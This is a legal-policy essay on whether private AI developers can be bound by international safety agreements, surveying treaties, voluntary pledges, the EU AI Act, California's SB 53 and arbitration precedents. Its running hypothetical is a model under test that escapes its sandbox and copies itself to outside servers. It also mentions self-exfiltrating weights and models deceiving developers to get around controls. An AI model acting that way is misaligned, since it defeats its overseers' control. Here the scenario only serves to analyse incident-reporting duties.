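# Can private AI developers become bound parties to international safety agreements?

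## What it means for a company to be bound by an international agreement

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They answer mainly to the law of their host state, the state where they have their legal seat or do their main work. Governments negotiate and join international agreements on dangerous technologies, and each government then regulates the companies within its reach. If a company breaks the resulting rules, a foreign government or an international body normally has to raise the matter with the host state. A handful of legal concepts determine whether a frontier developer could instead owe safety duties that somebody outside its host state can enforce.

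### Treaties, parties and consent

A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, between states or between states and international organisations. An entity becomes a party by consenting to the treaty, and then owes the other parties the duties it sets out. Consent usually takes two steps. First, a representative signs the treaty, which signals approval of the text and at most obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose before ratification. The state then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and so formally accepts it as binding. Many treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they take effect for anyone.

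A long time can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. By late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it. So the convention was not in force, and the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, was not bound by any of its substantive duties.

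A treaty does not bind those who have not consented to it. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main treaty about treaties, sets out this rule for states. The idea behind it is older. In a 1949 debate in the legal committee of the United Nations General Assembly, one delegate called it well established that the rules binding states come from their own free will.

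Companies have only part of this protection. Foreign governments cannot make a developer a party to their treaty by naming it in the text, but the developer's host state can impose the same duties by statute without the company's consent.

### One duty, two routes

A duty to report serious AI incidents shows how much depends on how a company is bound. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, suggests that states could introduce a mandatory warning system for AI security incidents. Suppose they do, and any serious incident must be reported to an international agency within 72 hours. Suppose also that a model being tested at a frontier developer escapes its isolated environment and copies itself onto outside servers.

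If the duty is imposed through the host state, the treaty requires each party to ensure that developers in its jurisdiction report. The host state ratifies the treaty, enacts a statute and appoints a regulator. The developer reports to the regulator, and the regulator informs the agency. The developer's obligation is indirect because it applies only through the law of a state that joined the agreement. If the developer fails to report, the regulator can fine it. If the regulator learns of the failure and does nothing, the other parties have a complaint against the host state. They have no complaint against the developer under the treaty because it made no commitment to them.

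Alternatively, the developer could owe the report to the agency itself. A duty that an international instrument places on the company is a direct obligation, and it can be created in two ways. States can impose the duty on companies by treaty, which Baker describes as a less common approach in international law. The developer is then bound without being a party, much as citizens are bound by statutes they never signed. The developer can also become a party by consenting to the duty in an agreement with the agency or a group of states. AI companies have signed several safety pledges, but signing a pledge does not necessarily create a legal duty.

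Both kinds of direct obligation are possible only if a company can hold duties under international law, unless the signatories choose a national law to govern their agreement.

### Subjects of international law

A subject of international law is an entity that can itself hold rights or duties under that law. States are the original subjects, and for a long time lawyers recognised few others. The classic authority for recognising more is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question but is not itself binding.

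In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. That December, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United Nations could bring an international claim against a government responsible for such an injury. The UN Charter did not expressly give it that power, and until then international claims had been a matter for states. The judges ruled that it could, and they were unanimous about claims for damage to the organisation itself.

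The Court's reasoning has remained relevant since the case. It held that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike in nature or have the same rights, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. The United Nations was a subject of international law, though it was not a state and did not have all of a state's rights and duties. It had the capacities that its purposes and functions required.

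Legal capacity can be partial, so someone arguing that a frontier developer could owe one incident report to one agency doesn't have to show that the developer resembles a state, or that it could send ambassadors or claim territory. But the opinion supports this argument only in part, because it concerned a body that states had created by treaty for public purposes, while a developer is created under national company law and usually works for profit. The opinion also dealt mainly with the power to bring a claim, and for companies the harder question is whether anyone can bring a claim against them. Lawyers still disagree about whether a company can have this kind of capacity.

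### Five questions for any instrument

The word "binding" hides a good deal. A document can bind somebody other than the company, or bind the company towards somebody who will never complain. Five questions bring this out:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. To whom?
3. Under what law?
4. Who decides whether it was broken?
5. What follows a breach?

The third question matters more than it may seem to. A duty that exists only in the host state's statute disappears when the host state repeals the statute. The fourth separates a duty from a statement of good intentions, because a company that is the sole judge of its own compliance will seldom find itself in breach. For the incident report the answers look like this:

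| Question | Report routed through the host state | Report owed by the company itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | The host state under the treaty; the developer under a national statute | The developer |
| To whom? | The state owes the other parties; the developer owes its regulator | The international agency or the other parties |
| Under what law? | International law for the state, national law for the developer | International law, or whatever law the agreement names |
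| Who decides on a breach? | National regulators and courts for the developer; the treaty's own procedure for the state | An outside body whose authority the agreement establishes, such as a tribunal |
| What follows? | A national penalty for the developer; diplomatic pressure or treaty measures against the state | Whatever the agreement provides, for example a payment or the loss of a benefit |

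### The default model: companies reached through states

Existing law and the best-known treaty proposals mostly belong in the middle column. Under the final clauses of the Council of Europe convention, only the organisation's member states, the outside states that helped draft the convention and the European Union may sign, and only other states may join afterwards, so no company can become a party. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 civil society and industry representatives took part in the negotiations as observers. Companies can sign other agreements with the organisation. In October 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced one with Microsoft on a framework for cooperation over human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

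The convention leaves it to each party to deal with private developers. Under Article 3, a party must address the risks created by private actors' AI activities and declare how it will do so. It may apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, a party does not necessarily need new legislation, since administrative and even voluntary measures can be enough. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Developers doing the same work in two countries could therefore face a statute in one and a voluntary code in the other, even though both countries comply with the convention.

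Most of the convention might not apply to the escaped model if the incident happened during testing. The convention excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 25 would still apply, under which parties exchange relevant information "as appropriate", including information on risks that arise in research and in the private sector. States owe this duty to one another. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports periodically to a conference of the parties, and parties seek to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. There is no compulsory tribunal, and no penalty for a state that does not disclose an incident.

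The same structure appears in drastic proposals, so diplomatic caution alone does not seem to explain it. The most drastic, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters describe themselves as not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to be reported to an international agency before they start.

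Under the draft treaty, the state would report training even when a private company does it. Each party would set up a domestic agency to penalise researchers and organisations that carry out forbidden research. The state where a suspected site lies would have to grant international inspectors access within 24 hours. Disputes would be between a "Concerned Party" and a "Requested Party", both of them states. But the last resort could fall directly on a company, because parties could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of any "State or other actor" working towards superintelligence. A developer could therefore lose its data centre under a treaty that gave it no duties and no right to be heard.

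In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder "conditional AI safety treaty". Government AI safety institutes would periodically examine models that exceed a set amount of training computation during their development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the states parties would have to ensure that development paused. Developers would also undergo audits of their security and management. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to be required to report incidents of harm, but they treat this as groundwork for a treaty, under which "states parties will bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. They also describe an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would issue certificates of compliance to states rather than companies.

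### Why some want more

The default model, in which states bind companies through domestic law, has solid advantages. If a state ratifies an agreement and implements it properly, the agreement covers every developer in the country, including those that would have refused to sign and those not yet founded. An agreement made directly with companies covers only those that sign it. States also have courts, police and control over the land where data centres stand.

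All of this assumes that the host state knows what is happening and is willing to act. As Baker points out, corporate laboratories now design nearly all of the most powerful models, train them on chips from private manufacturers and run them in commercial data centres. The same few companies hold the relevant information. In the incident example, the developer learns of the escape first and may be the only one who knows for some time. To address this, the draft superintelligence treaty would let employees report directly to the international agency, protect them from retaliation and void any confidentiality agreement that stood in the way. Individuals could then bypass the host state, but the company itself would still have no obligations to the agency.

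The host state's willingness is the harder problem. It may see its leading developer as an asset in a race with other states, depend on the developer for its own security, or prefer that foreigners not hear of an embarrassing failure. Baker notes that the United States and China have traditionally been reluctant to accept international restrictions that affect their sovereignty or national security, and Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty needs both countries to work. If either stays out, it has no duty under the treaty that other states could invoke over the developers it hosts. A direct promise from a developer would not depend on the host state's ratification, so it could in principle fill part of that gap, though how much is less clear. Baker expects that even if a treaty placed duties directly on companies, states would still have the main responsibility for enforcing them and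 remedying breaches.

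## What AI developers have signed so far and whether it binds them

Since 2023, frontier developers have made many direct promises about safety, usually at a government's request. Nearly all of these promises are soft law, meaning written standards that create no legal duty. Six instruments contain most of them. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from American and foreign companies. That same year the G7, a group of seven advanced economies, published a code of conduct under its "Hiroshima process". A wider group of companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the European Union followed with a code of practice in 2025. The two newest instruments are a White House accord of 29 September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026.

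| Instrument | Who owes the duty? | To whom? | Under what law? | Who decides whether it was broken? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Nobody in particular | None | Each company | Nothing |
| Hiroshima code, 2023, with OECD reporting | Nobody; companies may choose to report | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Nobody in particular | None | Each company, using its own risk thresholds | Nothing |
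| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | The AI Act binds every provider on the EU market, signatory or not | The EU | EU law | The European Commission, under review by the EU's Court of Justice | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | The US government, informally | None | No public body; auditors report to the company's board | No penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | None | Nobody | Nothing |

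### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in July 2023 to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to test their models by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run the model). They also agreed to reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can do, study risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change.

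The document describes these commitments as voluntary. The companies "intend" them to stay in effect until regulation covers substantially the same issues. The document is not addressed to anyone who could insist that the companies keep the commitments, and it provides no procedure for complaints.

Suppose again that a model under test copies itself onto outside servers. The red-teaming commitment covers a model's ability to self-replicate, so a signatory should have tested for this danger. The commitments are much less specific about what the developer should do after the escape. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information and to set up or join a forum for it, but they set no deadline and named no recipient. A developer that kept quiet for a month would find that hard to defend in public, but nobody could point to a term it had broken.

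The scope was also narrow at first. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's most advanced models at the time, such as GPT-4. A company slightly behind its rivals could release one model after another that these commitments did not cover. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the test in September 2023 to compare a model with the company's own most advanced model.

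### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues then scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched for material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. A company scored one point if this material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

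The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. Model weight security, a commitment measured by three indicators, was the weakest area by far, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

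These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so parts of the text suited them poorly. Apple had signed only about five months before the search period ended. The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did, because a company might have red-teamed its models anyway.

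Even so, the study is useful to anyone drafting a stronger agreement. Wang and colleagues had to write their own scoring criteria because the commitments did not make clear what would count as fulfilment, and a tribunal would face the same problem. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to a company's place in the supply chain and requiring disclosures that the public can verify, such as a report six months after signing.

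### Seoul and Hiroshima

The Seoul commitments are more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments hosted, and four more joined later. The companies include Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

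This is close to the conditional pause that Scholefield and colleagues propose, except that no government institute judges the risk. Each company sets its own threshold, measures the risk and decides whether the risk exceeds the threshold. It may take advice from outsiders, including its home government, and may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. No one could challenge a company in court for raising its threshold shortly before a release.

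The Hiroshima code has no signatories in the ordinary sense. The G7 governments published it in October 2023 as a list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, so it resembles the UN's codes for corporations in form. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, added a reporting system in which companies fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code and the OECD publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part. Using the same questionnaire for every company makes them easier to compare, which partly addresses Wang and colleagues' complaint about missing disclosure. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company that declines to report breaks no rule.

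### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies met for lunch at the White House and agreed a one-page text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed dates with a government task force in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. Together, the four commitments and their dates are:

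1. **An internal team** to monitor model safety, in place by 31 December 2026.
2. **An independent external auditor** to assess whether the company's controls work, hired by 31 December 2026.
3. **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and to prevent it from hacking other systems. A roadmap is due by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.
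4. **A committee of the board of directors** to review the findings. The companies "aim" to hold a first meeting by 31 January 2027.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

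Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives it the same legal standing as the pledges of 2023 and 2024. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism, and the December dates did not add one. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them, so the word seems too strong. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could also meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and then wait a long time for results.

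The external auditor is still a real improvement on 2023, when no outsider had a role in checking compliance. But the reporting chain is weak, because the company selects the auditor and the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires a company to notify a government of an incident, so the auditor could learn of the escaped model without a foreign government hearing about it. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may well ask the companies about their progress, but it cannot penalize them under the accord.

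Defenders of the approach can cite the text's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg, whom Stan's sources describe as its chief architect, called it a start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods before a legislature fixes one, and let firms in different countries follow the same standard despite different legal systems. Critics doubt that a law will follow. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues report that Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, said after signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". On the same day, Trump promised that his government would not limit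 the technology. The 2023 commitments were also supposed to be a first step towards binding obligations, but three years later Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI.

### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, to consider a set of shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed and published the result on 4 December. Press reports disagree about whether it has signatories. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories", but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories.

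The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) supports Faisal. It does not mention a signature. It describes the companies as participants who "contributed to the development of the Principles" and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming the principles. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, similarly describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies. The principles therefore have contributors and supporters but no signatories, and helping to write a text does not amount to consenting to be bound by it.

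Signing would have changed little, because the foundation states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and most of the ten principles are too broad for anyone to prove a breach. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. A few passages are more definite. According to Faisal, decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom, must stay with a human being. A company that signed and then automated such decisions could be embarrassed by a comparison between its conduct and the principles, but nobody could bring a claim.

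### The EU Code of Practice and the law behind it

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

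The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies follow the AI Act, a regulation that places duties on every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A company that follows the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that has not signed the code has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance by other adequate means.

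The first list of signatories, from August 2025, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in another way that it met the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider that withholds requested documents or refuses access to a model for evaluation.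 The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

Signing itself has one small legal effect, since Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The code also sets specific numbers where the Act is vague. The Act requires a provider to report a serious incident "without undue delay", while the code gives a signatory five days to make its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The code expressly includes a model that exfiltrates its own weights, which is almost exactly the incident in the example. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, so if the escape happened during testing of an unreleased model, the company could argue that no enforceable duty supported the five-day deadline.

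The EU AI Act already places a safety duty on an American developer that an authority outside the United States can enforce. The EU needed neither the developer's consent nor a treaty with the United States to create that duty. But the EU has this power because the developer wants to do business in Europe. A developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use, or sold it only outside Europe, could stay largely beyond the Act's reach.

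### How California makes companies keep their own promises

A legislature can also attach a penalty to a promise that companies have already made. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

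Under SB 53, such a large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Seoul signatories had voluntarily promised largely the same thing. The developer must then follow its framework. If it does not, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or that fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report is normally due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

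The approach has two gaps. A company writes its own framework and may weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the attorney general can enforce only the current version. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped but hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if it fit another category, most likely the one for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

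The penalty is small for companies of this size, and the duty depends on American politics. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state rules on AI. Foreign governments have no role in enforcement. The statute lets California's authorities send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't provide for sending them to an international agency.

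### When a broken pledge becomes deception

Older laws against deception can apply to promises that no AI statute mentions. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The law applies even when the company made the statement voluntarily.

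Privacy law grew in this way. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. A first deception often leads only to an order, and the heavy penalties come when the company breaks it. An AI developer that advertised external safety audits without having hired an auditor would be a natural target for the FTC, but it is unclear whether the agency would act. When Trump listed the authorities that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC.

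In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident sued Nike under state consumer law over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the constitution protected the statements as part of a political debate. The state's Supreme Court treated them as commercial speech, which the law can punish if it is false or misleading. Nike later settled for $1.5 million without a trial on whether the statements were true. California has since narrowed the right of people who were not harmed to bring such suits, but public prosecutors can still use the same laws.

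Shareholders can also sue for their losses under federal securities law, which forbids false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling shares. This matters more as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic, for instance, has issued a prospectus for a stock market listing. A false statement in it that an independent auditor had approved the company's controls could be expensive if the share price fell when the truth came out.

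Vague pledges are much safer for the company. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the ethics code that the company publicly promoted. The court regarded the code as a statement of aspirations and not a guarantee that everyone would obey it. Courts would probably treat much of the 2023 text the same way, since it promises to "work toward" or "prioritize" something. The law of deception also concerns false statements about present facts and intentions, so a developer that sincerely promised to pause at a certain threshold and later openly abandoned the promise has probably deceived no one.

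Only a regulator, a prosecutor, or an investor who lost money can pursue these remedies. A foreign government that feared an escaped model could send evidence to the FTC or California's attorney general, but neither would have to open a case.

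## Whether a company can legally be a party

The laws that currently make a developer's promises enforceable, such as the AI Act and the American rules on deception, are national or EU laws. International law could bind a developer in three ways. The company could sign a treaty alongside states. States could place a duty on the company in a treaty that only they have signed. Or the company and a state could make another kind of agreement, such as a contract, governed by international law. People often confuse these possibilities and conclude that, because companies are not among the signatories to treaties, international law cannot bind them at all.

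### Signing a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties appears to exclude companies. Article 1 limits it to treaties between states, and Article 2 defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Even if a developer signed a treaty, it would not be a party in this sense.

Under Article 3, however, agreements between states and "other subjects of international law" keep whatever legal force they have independently of the convention. If several states and some other subject join the same agreement, the convention still governs the states' relations with one another. Governments that admitted companies to an AI treaty would therefore keep the ordinary treaty rules among themselves.

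The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) show that the gap was deliberate. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, prepared the text of the convention. Its 1962 draft defined a treaty as an agreement between "two or more States or other subjects of international law". It later cut "or other subjects of international law" because treaties made by international organisations have many special features, and covering them would have delayed the project. The commission said the cut did not reflect a change of opinion about such agreements. Its two examples of other subjects were international organisations and insurgent communities, neither of which looks much like a company.

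The convention does not determine who else might qualify as a subject of international law. Article 3 therefore helps a developer only if international law already recognises it as a subject for this purpose.

The International Court of Justice considered a closely related question in *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952). In 1933 the Persian government granted a British company a concession, a long-term right to extract oil, after the League of Nations had helped settle a dispute over an earlier concession. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain brought a case to the Court. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties. Britain argued, among other things, that the concession was also a treaty, since the two governments had settled their own dispute through it.

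The judges found, by nine votes to five, that they had no jurisdiction. They described the concession as "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it, and the League's involvement made no difference. Even the British judge, Arnold McNair, voted with the majority.

So an official setting does not turn a company's promise into a treaty. If a developer signed a safety contract with Britain at a UN summit, the UN's presence would give other governments no rights. But the Court decided only that the concession was not a treaty between two states, and did not have to decide whether international law could govern it in some other way.

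### Duties in a treaty the company has not signed

States can give a company duties without its signature. The usual starting point is a 1928 advisory opinion by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Railway officials in the Free City of Danzig had gone to work for the Polish railways under an agreement between Danzig and Poland. They sued the Polish railway administration in Danzig's courts for money they said it owed them. Poland objected that the agreement created rights and duties only between the two governments.

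The Court accepted that a treaty does not by itself create rights and duties for private individuals. But the states making a treaty may intend to adopt rules that do, and national courts can then enforce those rules. The Court found this intention in the agreement's wording and in how the two governments had applied it, so the officials could sue. They were claiming rights against a state, so the Court's remark about private duties was not needed to decide the case.

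The Vienna Convention did not settle the matter. The International Law Commission reported that its members disagreed over whether to include a provision on the rights and duties of individuals, and left it out. Even so, international criminal law has punished individuals since the Nuremberg trials, and parts of the law of war bind armed groups that never agreed to them.

Matos (2026), in *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors*, concludes from this practice that states can impose international duties on people and companies without their consent, but only if the rule is addressed to them. Matos would presume that a rule is not addressed to them unless the states make that intention clear. To bind developers directly, an incident-reporting treaty would therefore have to state that developers must report, not only that states must make them report.

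The drafters would also have to specify who can bring a complaint. In Matos's view, duties that states impose on private actors resemble criminal prohibitions in that they protect a common interest and are not owed to any particular state. A court's rules may still give certain states or bodies the right to bring a case.

Lawyers disagree about how far this power reaches. Dörr (2020), in *Corporate responsibility in (public) international law*, limits it to people and companies within the states' personal jurisdiction, which broadly means their own nationals. Matos requires no such link, so a small group of states could in principle impose a duty on a foreign company. But those states must respect the sovereignty of the country where the company is, which could complain if it had not agreed. For an American developer, the two theories lead to nearly the same result, since the United States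 could contest any such treaty it had not joined. The EU largely avoids this problem by regulating what companies place on its own market.

#### Shipowners and oil spills

Treaties on oil pollution have placed liability on private companies for decades. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, states adopted a convention on civil liability in 1969 and an expanded version in 1992. The registered owner of the ship, usually a company, is liable for pollution damage even if it was not at fault, with a few exceptions such as war. The owner can normally limit its total liability. Owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or other financial security. Victims sue in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, and courts in the other member states must normally recognise the judgment.

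Shipowners are not parties to these conventions, but Dörr counts the duties in civil liability treaties among the few genuine international obligations of companies. That label is debatable, because courts in countries such as the United Kingdom apply national statutes that put the conventions into effect. Still, these conventions leave states much less discretion than the Council of Europe's AI convention does, because they specify who pays, for what and in which courts.

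A similar treaty for AI would let people sue a developer in their own country's courts if its escaped model damaged their systems. They could then enforce the judgment in the developer's host state, if that state had joined. Such a treaty suits compensation better than prevention, since victims have no claim until they have suffered damage or incurred costs to prevent it.

#### Two media companies before the Lebanon tribunal

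One international tribunal, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, has convicted a company. The UN and the Lebanese government negotiated an agreement creating the tribunal to try those responsible for the 2005 bombing that killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister. Lebanon's parliament had not ratified the agreement, so the UN Security Council brought it into force by resolution in 2007. In 2014 the tribunal charged two Lebanese media companies, and a senior journalist at each, with contempt of court over reports about supposed confidential witnesses.

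The tribunal's rules allowed it to punish any "person" who knowingly interfered with justice. The judge hearing the cases took this to mean only human beings. Appeals panels overruled him in October 2014 and January 2015 and read the word to include companies, partly because Lebanese criminal law already held companies liable. The judge later acquitted the broadcaster, Al Jadeed, and an appeals panel upheld the acquittal in 2016. That year he convicted Akhbar Beirut, a newspaper publisher, and fined it €6,000 and its editor €20,000.

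This precedent is narrow, because contempt rules protect a court's own proceedings and the tribunal had no power to try a company for the bombing itself. But neither company had consented to the tribunal's authority, and being a company was no defence.

### A contract under international law

A willing company can instead make a contract with a state and agree that international law will govern it, at least in part. The best-known argument for such an internationalised contract comes from *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), an arbitration that the French law professor René-Jean Dupuy decided alone.

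The case concerned 14 oil concessions that Libya had granted between 1955 and 1968, and which two American companies held. Libya nationalised 51% of their interests in 1973 and the rest in 1974. The concessions provided for arbitration, but Libya refused to take part, so the President of the International Court of Justice appointed Dupuy under the procedure in the contracts. His reasoning had five steps:

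1. A state and a company can choose the law of their contract, and it need not be the state's own law. These concessions applied Libyan law only where it agreed with international law. Otherwise they applied general principles of law, including those used by international tribunals.
2. Three features brought the contracts under international law: this choice of law, the arbitration clause, and their character as long-term development agreements, in which the companies invested heavily and received protection against later changes in Libyan law.
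3. A company with such a contract has a limited international capacity. It does not acquire the status of a state, but it can invoke under international law the rights that the contract gives it.
4. Libya had exercised its sovereignty, and had not surrendered it, when it promised to leave the companies' rights unchanged without their consent. It could not later rely on its sovereignty to break the promise.
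5. Libya therefore had to perform the contracts, and compensation alone was not enough.

Libya never gave the concessions back. Later in 1977 it settled with the companies by agreeing to supply crude oil worth $152 million.

All of this rests heavily on the reasoning of Dupuy, who decided the case alone. An award binds only the parties to the case, and Libya did not argue its side at the hearings. Unlike Dupuy, the arbitrators in two other cases over similar Libyan concessions, Gunnar Lagergren in *BP v. Libya* (1973) and Sobhi Mahmassani in *LIAMCO v. Libya* (1977), allowed compensation but did not order Libya to restore the concessions. Critics such as the international lawyer M. Sornarajah see internationalisation as a theory designed to shield foreign investors from the laws of the countries they invest in.

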